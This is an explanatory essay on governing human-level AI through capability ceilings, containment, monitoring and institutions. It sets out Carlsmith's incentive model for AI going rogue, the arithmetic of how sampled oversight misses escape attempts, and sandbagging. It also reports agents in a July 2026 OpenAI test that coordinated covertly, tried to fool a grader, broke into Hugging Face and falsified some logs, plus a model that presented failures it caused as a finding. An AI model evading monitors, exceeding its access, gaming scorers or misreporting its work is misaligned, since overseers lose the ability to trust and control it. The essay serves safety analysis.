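# Governing roughly human-level AI through control and institutions

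## What governing human-level AI would mean

Superintelligence is AI that greatly outperforms the best humans and human organisations at nearly all cognitive work. Some scientists, campaigners and politicians want governments to ban or delay it, and Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, described bills with that aim in the United States and Britain. Such a ban would leave open what to do about less capable AI. One answer is to permit and govern AI of roughly human ability, meaning AI that can do most cognitive jobs about as well as skilled people. Governing it would mean containing it, watching it, and adapting the laws and organisations that already restrain capable people. Supporters of this approach are betting that such AI can be governed and that this will remain true.

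The physicist Anthony Aguirre set out a version of this structure in *Keep The Future Human* (2025). He heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology. Aguirre would have governments prohibit a runaway to superintelligence, using definitions as crisp as possible and checks that inspectors can carry out in practice. He thinks general, powerful AI systems should be managed instead, and that strong institutions are crucial for this because such systems already exist and involve many grey areas. An institution here is a lasting, enforced set of rules and roles that shapes what its members do, such as courts or professional licensing.

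In 2023, OpenAI suggested a two-tier approach, with special oversight for superintelligence and light regulation for less capable AI. Its *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) still favoured minimal new rules for AI near the capabilities of the time. People who want to govern human-level AI ask for considerably more regulation below superintelligence, because they think human-level AI could do serious harm if nobody restrained it.

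### The human-level band

An AI system's abilities rise very unevenly, so "human level" has to cover a range of systems that match skilled people at most cognitive work but are far better at some tasks and worse at others. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, similarly defines artificial general intelligence (AGI), the industry's long-standing goal, as AI that equals most human experts "at most intellectual tasks you can do with a computer". This definition leaves out physical work, dealing with other people, and most actual jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many. Even by this limited measure, Mollick judged Claude Fable 5.2, a model Anthropic released in November 2026, to be only "almost" there.

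AI is very capable in its strongest areas, such as mathematics. On 20 November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found by working with Claude. The hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians ran several proof-checkers over it and confirmed it the next day, according to Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026). The mathematician Terence Tao had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. In the preceding six months, OpenAI had solved another of mathematics' most prestigious problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, and had released 706 significant results in a single batch.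 An AI proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis had already appeared by October, and human experts had worked through that one, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

The AI worked more independently on some of these results than on others. In Alpöge's account, reported in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), the mathematician chose the direction of the search, starting with an easier version of the setting and then moving to another in which two ideas looked likely to combine. Claude supplied a crucial suggestion near the end. Claude needed less help with Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic reports that Claude, working largely autonomously, produced the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. But the goal was fixed in advance, Andrew Wiles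 had published a human proof in 1995, and Claude could check by computer whether each step was valid.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models ordinary office work from their own employer, the research group Epoch AI, including graphic design and planning research projects. They graded the output by the standards Epoch applies to its staff. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but if a human had submitted the work, every task would have been sent back for revision or rejected.

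When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1, given many examples of the house style, drew a chart too cluttered to read. The models did better at clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, and one basic charting task had become so easy that the team dropped it from the test and now partly automates it. Three weeks later, Hong repeated the exercise with six models, including the newest from Anthropic and OpenAI, and none met the employee standard (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) similarly concluded that AI is automating some components of AI research while humans remain involved.

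Eliezer Yudkowsky, a veteran advocate of AI safety, compared the Riemann proof to a private company announcing that it had made a million tons of 15% enriched uranium. Williams accepts that this may be right, but also that the skill behind such proofs may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding. Epoch's results fit the second possibility somewhat better, at least for now. They don't refute Yudkowsky, since a system can be dangerous even if it is bad at graphic design.

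Uneven abilities make the upper edge of the band hard to draw. A system could surpass the best humans at finding holes in software and still botch a chart, and an average over all its abilities would put it well inside the band. The abilities that matter most for safety are the ones that would help a system escape or defeat the people in charge of it. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the British bill defines the systems it would curb in roughly those terms. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the American counterpart from Sanders and Casar, includes any AI that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, so it would forbid much of the band as well.

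### Models, copies and agents

A modern AI model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a vast set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets these weights. In the first stage, pretraining, the model predicts the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. Post-training then uses examples, feedback and practice on tasks to shape the model's skills and conduct. No programmer writes the resulting behaviour line by line, so developers have to test a model to find out what it can do.

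A trained model's weights are a file. Anyone with the file and enough suitable computers can run as many copies at once as the computers allow. Training is expensive, but running another copy requires only more computing time. Someone who steals the weights of a human-level model could therefore use them to do the work of many people.

An agent is a model that uses tools in a loop. Given a goal, it takes an action such as running a program or sending a message, reads the result and chooses the next action. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Jason Li and Lynette Bye, Epoch AI, 2026) concluded that the computing capacity now under construction could support more agents than the United States has workers. This complicates the idea of a band, because "human-level" describes what one copy can do with one task, not how many copies there are or how fast they work. A hundred thousand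 well-coordinated copies might outperform any human organisation even if no single copy is remarkable, and by the definition above that would start to look like superintelligence.

One common proposal for keeping models at roughly human level is a compute cap, a legal limit on the computation used to train a model. Computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. By a standard rule of thumb, pretraining a language model takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of pieces of text. A model with 100 billion weights that trains on 10 trillion pieces of text takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Inspectors can estimate this figure without agreeing on what intelligence is, using the number of chips and how long they ran.

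A cap on physical computation, though, only indirectly limits AI's abilities, which are what society cares about. Developers keep finding algorithms that get more ability out of the same computation. Effective compute, the usual measure that accounts for this, is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. It can keep rising while physical computation stays under the legal limit.

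### Alignment and control

Alignment means giving an AI system motives that its developers and society would endorse. Control means limiting the harm the system can do even if its motives are bad. A firm uses human versions of both when it hires a bookkeeper. It checks references, hoping to find someone honest, and requires a second signature on large payments in case the references were wrong.

For an AI agent in the same job, control would consist of containment and oversight. Containment limits what the agent can reach. For example, it might have no credentials for the payroll account and no way to send its own weights to another computer. Oversight means that people or other AI systems review what the agent does and can stop it. Together they guard against rogue behaviour, in which an AI system seeks or uses power against the intentions of those responsible for it.

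The case for governing human-level AI relies mostly on control, because developers cannot yet confirm a model's motives by inspecting it. Alignment would still help a great deal, because imperfect controls will work much better against a model that rarely tries to misbehave than against one that tries constantly.

Control is also the reason that advocates draw the line at superintelligence. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, makes this case by comparing superintelligent AI with nuclear weapons. It argues that superintelligent AI, unlike a bomb, could improve itself, replicate itself and resist being shut down, and that people have no technical means in sight to control systems more intelligent than themselves. The comparison is a weaker reason to relax about less capable AI, because any model's weights can be copied exactly and a system of ordinary human ability might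 well resist shutdown if its overseers were careless. Supporters of the human-level arrangement therefore have to believe that careful overseers would succeed in controlling a system that resisted them.

### A settlement or a bridge

An arrangement is stable if disturbances to it shrink over time. Suppose that inspectors fall behind on their reviews, or that one laboratory slightly exceeds the compute cap, and that each year the problem becomes k times as large. If k is below 1, the problem fades and the arrangement can go on indefinitely. If k is above 1, the arrangement lasts only until the problem outgrows any remedy. If it can survive a problem ten times the original size, it has more than twelve years when the problem grows by 20% a year, and a little over three when the problem doubles every year.

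People who call human-level AI stably governable can mean two different things. They can mean a lasting settlement, with no end date in view, in which every serious kind of disturbance shrinks over time. Or they can mean a temporary arrangement that holds for some years until something safer, such as reliable alignment methods, is ready. A temporary arrangement can tolerate slow decay if the safer replacement comes soon enough, and it has less time in which to fail by chance. An arrangement with a 1% chance of collapse each year has about a 10% chance of collapsing within a decade and about a 63% chance within a century.

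Advocates differ over whether they want a bridge or a settlement. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the US senator called for a permanent ban on superintelligence. A permanent ban needs a settlement. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, opposed that plan as going too far, but accepted that the world may need a temporary pause, possibly of some years, until there are much better ideas about regulation and alignment. Such a pause is a bridge, and Aguirre's proposal seems to be one too. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of the same work, Aguirre would close the gates to superintelligence and to uncontrollable AGI "at least for a while", and meanwhile build other kinds of AI and the institutions to manage them.

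The best-known public statement falls somewhere between a temporary measure and a permanent one. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on superintelligence, "not lifted before there is broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and controllably, along with strong public support. The AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton signed the statement, according to the encyclopedia article *Superintelligence ban*. The prohibition would have no fixed end date, and if the consensus never arrived it would become permanent, whether or not anyone intended that.

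### Four conditions

Either kind of stability requires four things at once, for as long as the arrangement is meant to last:

1. Capability stays within the band. No developer trains a system well past the upper edge, and better algorithms or post-training don't carry a permitted system over it.
2. Overseers can detect serious harm and stop it in time, including harm that an AI system is trying to hide.
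3. Institutions make compliance pay, and they limit the damage when somebody breaks the rules anyway. This applies to the companies that build and use AI, and perhaps to AI agents themselves.
4. The people in charge keep the arrangement going. They pay for it, enforce it, and don't drop it when it becomes costly or when a rival seems to be cheating.

Each of these can fail while the other three hold. A new training method could push a legal model above the band's upper limit even though its developer is honest and its overseers are diligent. Models within the band could become good at hiding their intentions from monitors. Inspectors could catch a company cutting corners, but the fine could be too small to make it stop. A government that fears losing an arms race could abandon controls that were working well.

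Strength in one area can partly offset weakness in another. Tight containment provides a margin of safety if a model turns out somewhat more capable than its developer thought, and liability rules can limit the damage from a harm that monitors missed. This only works up to a point, since fines cannot deter a system that has already escaped its overseers. All four conditions are also less likely to hold together than any one is alone. If each had a 90% chance of holding for ten years, independently of the others, the chance of all four holding would be about 66%. Real failures would probably be linked. For example, a government that loses interest in the ceiling is likely to neglect the inspectors too.

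The capability ceiling and the resolve of the people in charge are the hardest parts of the plan to maintain over time, because algorithms keep improving and governments change. Some people who would rather pause AI development immediately think this is the plan's weakest point. They argue that human-level AI will be so valuable that commercial pressure to continue will be intense, and that a model that can speed up safety research can also speed up the search for more capable AI. But they also think workers who lose their jobs to AI could supply much of the political will to keep a ceiling in place.

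## Why a small gap in ability makes control possible

An employer can give work to someone it does not fully trust if that person has no good way to cheat. The case for controlling human-level AI is that a system with bad motives might likewise behave well because every harmful plan open to it would probably fail. Control gets harder as the system becomes more able than the people watching it. In its *GDM AI Control Roadmap* (2026), Google DeepMind therefore treats control as a second line of defence for models at or moderately above human level, and expects it to become infeasible for vastly superintelligent ones.

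### When a system would go rogue

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith analyzed the incentives in a 2025 essay from the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* Incentives matter only if the system meets certain conditions. It has to make plans and carry them out, and it has to consider ways of gaining power that its overseers did not intend. Its goals also have to concern outcomes in the world, over a period long enough to gain power and then use it. Extra computers might be useful to a system with ten minutes to finish a coding task, but it would have no time to steal them. Carlsmith thinks that existing agents already meet many of these conditions, and that companies will keep building agents that do, because they want AI that can run long projects.

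Such a system compares its best rogue option with its best compliant one. Carlsmith's example is an employee who could hack into her company's payment system. If she succeeds, she gets about $10 million but has to live abroad under a false identity. She thinks her chances are 50-50. Apart from the odds, her choice depends on four things:

- Satisfaction (S): how much she values carrying on with her job as normal.
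- Ambition (A): how much she values the money, given a life on the run.
- Inhibition (I): how much she dislikes the lying and stealing along the way.
- Failure aversion (F): how much she wants to avoid a failed attempt, especially one that ends in arrest.

Carlsmith leaves the comparison in words, but a simplified formula makes it easier to see what each part does. If q is her chance of success, she steals when qA − I − (1 − q)F is greater than S. Solving for q gives the chance she needs before the theft looks worthwhile:

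q > (S + I + F) / (A + F)

Suppose that, on a common scale, S is 20, A is 100, I is 10 and F is 80. She then needs a 61% chance of success, so she stays honest if her chance is only 50%. A pay rise that lifts S to 50 raises the required chance to 78%, and some researchers propose comparable rewards for AI systems that cooperate. If S were still 20 but she had nothing to fear from failure (F = 0), a 30% chance would be enough. A model that expects its developer to replace it next month may be in roughly that position.

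Developers can work on an AI system's motives, its options, or both. Carlsmith thinks the debate about AI safety focuses too much on the extremes of AI that people could trust with unlimited power and controls that would hold against the worst possible motives. Societies reduce crime by making it hard to get away with and by teaching children that it is wrong, and neither method has to be perfect.

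These brakes mostly stop working on a system that could take over the world easily and by many routes. Its chance of success is close to 1, so the penalty for failure drops out of the formula. It can pick a route it doesn't mind taking, so inhibition shrinks too. It will then go rogue if it sees even a slight advantage in having taken over. For a human-level system under decent controls, the chance of success is small and all the other terms still count. This assumes that the system judges its chances well. One that overrates them will try anyway, and a failed attempt can still do damage.

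### Strategies people could not have found

In *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* (2025), Carlsmith gives superhuman strategies as the main reason that q is hard to keep low. These are plans for gaining power that people could not have thought of, or could not recognise as harmful while the system was carrying them out. People therefore cannot block the first kind in advance or interrupt the second kind once it is under way. Against a superintelligence, they would need help they could trust from something that also had superhuman abilities.

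Recognising a plan is usually easier than inventing it, which favours the overseers. A mathematical proof that took years to find may take far less time to check, especially if a computer can verify every step. But most harmful plans cannot be checked this way. For example, a security hole that an AI system deliberately leaves in a large program can look just like an ordinary mistake.

A system of roughly human ability has fewer superhuman strategies available to it than a more capable one. Carlsmith argues that if people could at least recognise every harmful plan it might try, the problem of superhuman strategies would go away. Overseers would still have to look in the right place at the right time.

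Equal ability doesn't make defence easy, either. Carlsmith imagines two equally skilled robbers, one trying to steal a painting from a museum and the other trying to protect it. The defender could think of any particular way to steal the painting, but there may be far too many to block them all, so the museum also needs guards to catch attempts that its locks don't stop.

A small gap also lets developers test their defences realistically. They can ask a team of attackers to break a containment system before they rely on it, but the result means little unless the attackers are about as capable as the AI. Skilled people, perhaps with help from weaker AI, can match a human-level AI in this test, but nobody can match a superintelligence. Even if a good team fails to break the system, that is limited evidence that it is secure, because the AI might notice a route the team missed.

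Oversight seems to weaken as the gap grows. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) pitted AI overseers against AI opponents in four games. They estimated that overseers would succeed about 9% to 52% of the time, depending on the game, against a system rated 400 points higher on an Elo scale, like the one used in chess, and less often against stronger systems. They tested models from early 2025, but the range suggests that the task matters a great deal as well as the gap.

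### The sweet spot

Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* (2025) calls the most useful range of ability a "sweet spot". AI in this range can greatly improve society's handling of AI risk, for example by doing alignment research, forecasting dangers or helping governments verify agreements, but has no real option of disempowering humanity, given the countermeasures in place. Better countermeasures extend the range upwards, because careful overseers may be able to contain a system that could escape from careless ones. The strategy is to reach this range, stay there as long as possible and use the AI for a great deal of safety work. Carlsmith calls the range above it the "spicy zone", where AI systems could disempower humanity and people rely on them choosing not to.

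Carlsmith is not at all sure that society will benefit from a sweet spot, a range of ability in which AI can help a great deal but can't yet take over. There might be no such range, because AI might already be able to take over by the time it can help much. The range might be so narrow that developers race through it. Or the AI might be capable of excellent safety research, but people might be unable to get it to do that research, perhaps because they can't tell good research from work that only looks good, or because the AI quietly sabotages the work.

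The idea also treats ability as a single quantity. A reader who replied to the essay called this an oversimplification, though a reasonable one for a toy model. Carlsmith notes that AI might become able to disempower humanity before it can greatly improve society's competence. This could happen if its abilities are uneven, for example if it is brilliant at hacking but poor at planning research.

Staying in the sweet spot makes most sense as a temporary measure, because the work done there is supposed to lead to something safer. A permanent arrangement could work even if the AI were no use for alignment research, as long as it was useful for other things. But the countermeasures would then have to hold indefinitely, with no better method on the way to replace them.

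### What inspection can catch

Overseers cannot closely check everything that many agents do, so they will often check a sample. Suppose they review a share p of a system's acts and detect a share d of the harmful acts they review. They catch any one harmful act with probability pd and miss it with probability 1 − pd. If a plan needs k harmful acts, and each is caught or missed independently, they miss all k with probability (1 − pd)ᵏ. The table gives this probability when d is 0.8.

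| Harmful acts the plan needs | 10% of acts reviewed | 50% reviewed | All reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 60% | 20% |
| 5 | 66% | 8% | 0.03% |
| 10 | 43% | 0.6% | below 0.01% |
| 30 | 8% | below 0.01% | below 0.01% |

Reviewing a tenth of all acts is a fairly good defence against a slow, complicated plan but almost no defence against a single act. Checking a smaller share gives less protection. Carlsmith describes an AI that needs five acts to copy itself out of the laboratory while overseers check one act in a thousand. Even if the overseers never misjudge an act they check, the AI escapes undetected 99.5% of the time.

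A system with the same preferences as the employee would go rogue only if it had at least a 61% chance of success, so it would not attempt a thirty-step theft that it had an 8% chance of completing unseen. It might well attempt a theft that takes a single step.

Some acts can do irreversible harm by themselves, such as sending a model's weights to an outside computer, deleting the only backups or synthesising a dangerous virus. These acts need approval before they happen. Checking more acts afterwards is not enough, because reviewers who look at everything still miss a single harmful act 20% of the time, and catching one may be useless if nobody can undo it. The review also needs to be better. Three reviewers who each catch 80% of harmful acts would together miss only 0.8%, provided that their mistakes were unrelated.

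Human approval has to be required fairly rarely to be of much use. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor warn that requiring a person to approve every action tends to make that person a rubber stamp, or else the system loses out to a less safe competitor. They also recommend designing systems so that people can reverse an AI's actions. Fewer actions then need approval in advance, because people can check the reversible ones later.

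The formula understates how hard it is to oversee a real opponent. An AI system could choose acts that reviewers are likely to misread, which lowers d. It could also wait, attempting something harmful only once in a very large number of acts. Such a system would probably look perfect throughout a trial period, even if overseers checked everything it did.

### Speed, opacity and uneven abilities

Overseers can check enough actions to detect an attack and still react too late. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, through "tens of thousands of automated actions" at high speed, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026). A random check of one action in a thousand would almost certainly have included some of these. But if no human reviewer sees the warning until the next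 morning, detection does little to stop the attack.

Carlsmith thinks scarce and slow oversight is a less fundamental problem than superhuman strategies, because money can do much to fix it. Trusted AI reviewers are faster and cheaper than people, and more computing power allows more reviewing. But the reviewers must be trustworthy, and a weaker model that people already trust is more likely to be good enough when the gap in ability between it and the model it reviews is small.

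A check at the start of a task can also go out of date. *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026) reports that Daniel Alabi, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, thinks OpenAI mistakenly relied on a single early assessment of the model's intent. Alabi would reassess a long task whenever the AI gains a new capability, asking which tools it can use and whether it should continue. This assumes that stopping is safe. It usually is, but Carlsmith gives the exception of an AI system in the middle of a war, where freezing it might let the enemy invade.

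People also cannot see directly what a model is thinking. An act that looks innocent may be obviously harmful to someone who knows the reason for it, so d would be higher if overseers understood the model better. Opacity also makes ability harder to measure, because a model might deliberately do badly in tests, which researchers call sandbagging, and appear human-level when it is more capable. Developers can partly guard against this by predicting a model's scores from its training and its performance elsewhere, then investigating if its actual scores are much lower.

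Uneven ability is probably the most serious of these problems, because it undermines the assumption that the gap is small. A system that is superhuman in only one field, such as hacking, may have strategies there that no human reviewer would recognise. Overseers could cut off the system's access to that field, but this is difficult with hacking because the barrier is usually software, which the system might be able to hack.

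*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) looks beyond single systems to the gap between AI's consequential capabilities and society's combined capacity to understand, monitor and interrupt what AI does. By this measure, fairly limited systems can be hard to control if there are enough of them or they are connected to important decisions. Limiting each model's ability would not by itself stop the gap from widening. Even a constant gap may already be unsafe, though a widening one may still leave an adequate margin for some time.

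### Ordinary controls without a ceiling

Narayanan and Kapoor want strong controls on AI but see no need to limit its capability. They distinguish capability from power, by which they mean the ability to change one's environment. A very capable system with few permissions has little power. In their account, people who fear superintelligence rely on alignment because they doubt that anyone can stop capable AI from gaining dangerous amounts of power. Narayanan and Kapoor would focus on preventing AI from gaining that power. Engineers already know many ways to do this. A circuit breaker stops a system when it crosses a preset limit, and a fail-safe returns it to a safe state when it malfunctions. Under the rule of least privilege, a system gets only the access its task requires. Audits and live monitoring let people intervene when needed without approving every action.

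Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to hand over responsibility gradually. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible stole them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with something important. Businesses also have a financial reason to be careful, since badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be profitable. Among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo has done well, while the more aggressive Cruise lost its licence and was due to close. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that social media went differently, because its harms were hard to trace to a particular product and regulators were slow.

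One objection is that a deceptive system might behave well until it has enough power to stop pretending. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem in which defenders have advantages, such as being able to examine the model's internals. They call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that further research could show the true risk to be zero. They also think that keeping powerful AI in few hands would concentrate power and make society less resilient.

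Some simulations support the claim that controls can work across a large gap in ability. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) compared a simulated superintelligent agent with one that acted almost at random. Adding chokepoints cut the stronger agent's advantage from about 77-fold to 18-fold in a digital setting, and from about 82-fold to 43-fold in a physical one. These are big reductions, but they still leave the stronger agent with a large advantage. A simulation also contains only the routes its designers thought of, so it provides little evidence about strategies that people could not have imagined.

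Narayanan and Kapoor disagree less than it first appears with people who want a ceiling, because they also rely on a small gap. They think control is much more tractable if AI is not meaningfully more capable than people who use AI. They expect this to hold without any law, since they think trained humans are already near the limit of what is possible in many fields. They made two predictions that can test this: AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If the predictions fail, ordinary controls might still be enough for human-level AI, but something would have to keep the gap small, and a legal ceiling is the obvious candidate. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) objects more broadly, calling it "deeply wrong" to see AI as merely a new tool that people can control without technical breakthroughs.

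OpenAI describes two schools of thought, one that sees AI as a "normal technology" and one that expects superintelligence to develop and spread at unprecedented speed. If the second is right, OpenAI does not expect typical regulation to do much. It says nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to robustly align and control them.

The Hugging Face break-in did not settle whether ordinary controls are enough or AI ability needs a ceiling. Klonick (2026) argues in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that the real lesson was that self-serving hype steers regulators toward the wrong fixes, not that AI had gone rogue. Those who favour ordinary controls can reasonably say that a better test environment would have prevented the break-in, though advocates of a ceiling can answer that OpenAI had every reason to build a secure one and still didn't manage it.

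### Whether control is impossible anyway

In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2022) argues that advanced AI cannot be fully controlled. Computer scientists normally check that a problem is solvable before they invest in solving it, but Yampolskiy found no proof or rigorous argument that AI control is solvable even in principle. On this view, people can at best make AI safer, not completely safe, and that isn't enough when human survival is at stake.

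Yampolskiy concentrates on the worst case, a superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself, because a solution to the hardest problem would also handle easier ones. But even if nobody can control a self-improving superintelligence, people may still be able to control something much weaker. Yampolskiy leaves most of the easier cases to future work, but accepts that a simple program for playing noughts and crosses is fully controllable and that some types of control may be possible in certain situations. However, Yampolskiy thinks partial control is likely to be insufficient in most cases.

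Control of human-level AI certainly can't be guaranteed. Safety is hard to measure even in conventional software, and no containment system will be perfect. How much this matters depends on how much damage a failure does. The paper itself repeats the observation that people may get only one chance at the worst-case problem but several at easier ones. Societies already live with imperfect control over dangerous people, because most crimes leave the police and the courts intact. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) similarly distinguishes levels of control, where losing control at a lower, less crucial level need not mean losing it at a higher one. If an AI agent defrauds a bank, the bank has lost control of the agent, but the state may still be able to shut the agent down. The paper also warns that people can lose some degree of control to AI far below superintelligence, so capping AI's capabilities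 does not remove the problem.

Yampolskiy expects advancing technology to eventually force people to confront the hardest case, superintelligence, and he describes limits on what an AI system can do as temporary measures at best. A ceiling on AI ability is meant to avoid that case by ensuring that superintelligence is never built. Most of the argument for relying on control depends on that ceiling holding.

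Yampolskiy claims that several AI systems are harder to make safe than one. This problem is more immediate because it hardly depends on superintelligence. If each human-level agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing a serious harm that gets past its controls, a million agents would cause about a hundred such harms a year. Society might cope with a hundred separate frauds or break-ins. But copies of one model share the same weaknesses and probably the same motives, so a method of escape that works for one may work for thousands at the same time.

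## Containing and monitoring the systems

Developers rely on several safeguards at once, so a system that gets past one still faces the others. Each safeguard needs a team to carry it out and someone to fund it.

### The duties

The team that deploys an agent decides what it can access, and should give it only the files, credentials and network connections its task requires. The team usually also runs the agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that limits what the agent's programs can affect outside it. These restrictions reduce the damage if the agent misbehaves, or if an outsider tricks it into misbehaving, but they also make the agent less useful. An agent with no internet access can't search the web, and one with no means of payment can't book a flight, so customers will keep asking developers to loosen the limits.

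The developer's security staff protect the weights by keeping the files on a small number of well-guarded computers and restricting which employees can access them. This guards against spies and criminals, as well as a model that tries to copy itself. Protecting the weights matters even if the model behaves perfectly, because nobody can get stolen weights back, and a thief can run them without the developer's other safeguards. The burden falls mainly on researchers, who have to work through these restrictions whenever they want to study or modify a model.

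Automatic systems log what each agent does, along with its written reasoning, which researchers call its chain of thought. AI monitors read the logs, and people review what they flag. Logs let overseers notice an attack under way or reconstruct one afterwards, provided that the agent can't edit them, but they don't stop an attack by themselves. Monitoring uses computing power that could otherwise do paid work, and some customers will object to a developer keeping records of their confidential business.

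A named person has to approve serious actions, such as deleting backups or changing the security settings of the agent's own environment, before the agent takes them, because the inspection arithmetic showed how easily later checks miss a single act. Approval takes time and attention, so the list of these actions has to be short.

Developers can also release a model in stages, first to a few of their own researchers, then to more staff, then to selected customers and finally to the public. At each stage, safety staff check how the model has behaved before more people get it. They hope to find problems while few copies are running and the developer can still withdraw them all. The developer loses sales in the meantime, and a competitor may release first.

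Outside testers used to see a model mostly at the end of this process. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues that this is too late because some of the worst risks arise while a company is using an unreleased model internally. For example, the model might sabotage the training of its successor. Staged release therefore has to begin during training.

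Finally, somebody needs the power to stop a system. Engineers on call can halt a run that looks wrong, and more senior people can hold back a whole model. At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee of the foundation's board can hold back a model. Committee member Zico Kolter testified that it had formally asked for a delay twice and met no pushback, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that scrutinises OpenAI's governance. The campaign found this encouraging but lacked details of when and why the committee had acted. Using the power to stop a system delays work. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold.

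Companies perform these duties very unevenly. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic the highest overall grade and gave failing grades to xAI in the United States, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in Europe. A law that permitted human-level AI would presumably permit it for all of these companies, and weights stolen from the most careless one would be about as dangerous as those of the most careful.

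### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well several of its models could exploit software flaws, running them with weaker safeguards than its public products have. Some of the agents ended up attacking Hugging Face. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, sent two staff members to investigate, along with a contractor from Redwood Research, another safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives their findings.

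OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. They shared discoveries, divided the work and took assignments from one another. About 700 later joined the attack.

Many of the agents had impossible tasks, though neither they nor OpenAI knew this at the start. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Agents that were stuck looked for a general way to fool the automated scorer. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. The agents believed the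 scorer would check how they had reached their answers, but OpenAI's version did not, so the attack gained them nothing.

This was a modest kind of rogue behaviour by the standards of Carlsmith's analysis. The agents seem to have been aiming for a passing grade, and neither investigation describes a plan for lasting power. But access to other people's computers was useful for getting the grade, which was enough to motivate the attack. Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway.

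OpenAI had much of the evidence long before anyone put it together. An agent first left a note for other agents on 12 May, during training. Later that month an internal team noticed an agent using a message board and saw others reaching the internet without permission. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. Security staff closed the holes they knew about and rebuilt the affected system. The rebuild happened to erase the message board, but the people in charge of the response didn't know how much the agents had been communicating, and testing resumed. By 8 July the agents had a new board.

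The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July, and Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI did not find the agents until 19 July, when a security alert about unusual use of credentials led it to them. This was 68 days after the first note and eight days after the attack began. By then, agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI connected the agents to Hugging Face on 20 July.

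The logging mostly worked, but the review didn't. The inspection arithmetic holds only if a reviewer who catches a harmful act can get somebody to stop it. One team saw the early signs in May, but its observation didn't reach the people who had to decide in July whether testing was safe. More monitoring alone would not have fixed that. Companies also need a rule about who is told of a suspicious event and who is accountable for ignoring it.

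OpenAI quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible and delayed its largest training runs. It has promised more isolated sandboxes, less internet access, tighter control of weights and much more computing power for monitoring models' reasoning. It also set stricter alignment requirements for models throughout their development. Nearly all of these measures are ways to perform existing duties better, which is some evidence that the duties are the right ones. Anthropic and Meta later said that their own systems had also gone rogue, according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*.

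The METR investigation also gives an idea of how much work it takes to read the logs. Three people spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits. They had about 1,300 transcripts, each so long that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as "often-unreliable". About 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained entries the agents had falsified, though only on a small scale. OpenAI also set the dates that the investigators could examine, which excluded the earlier incidents in training and the later intrusion into its own systems.

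METR wants future investigations to go further and examine whether particular training runs reinforced the bad behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would address the cause. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder, and the developer would have to decide what to do with the model in the meantime.

### Better behaviour and suspected tests

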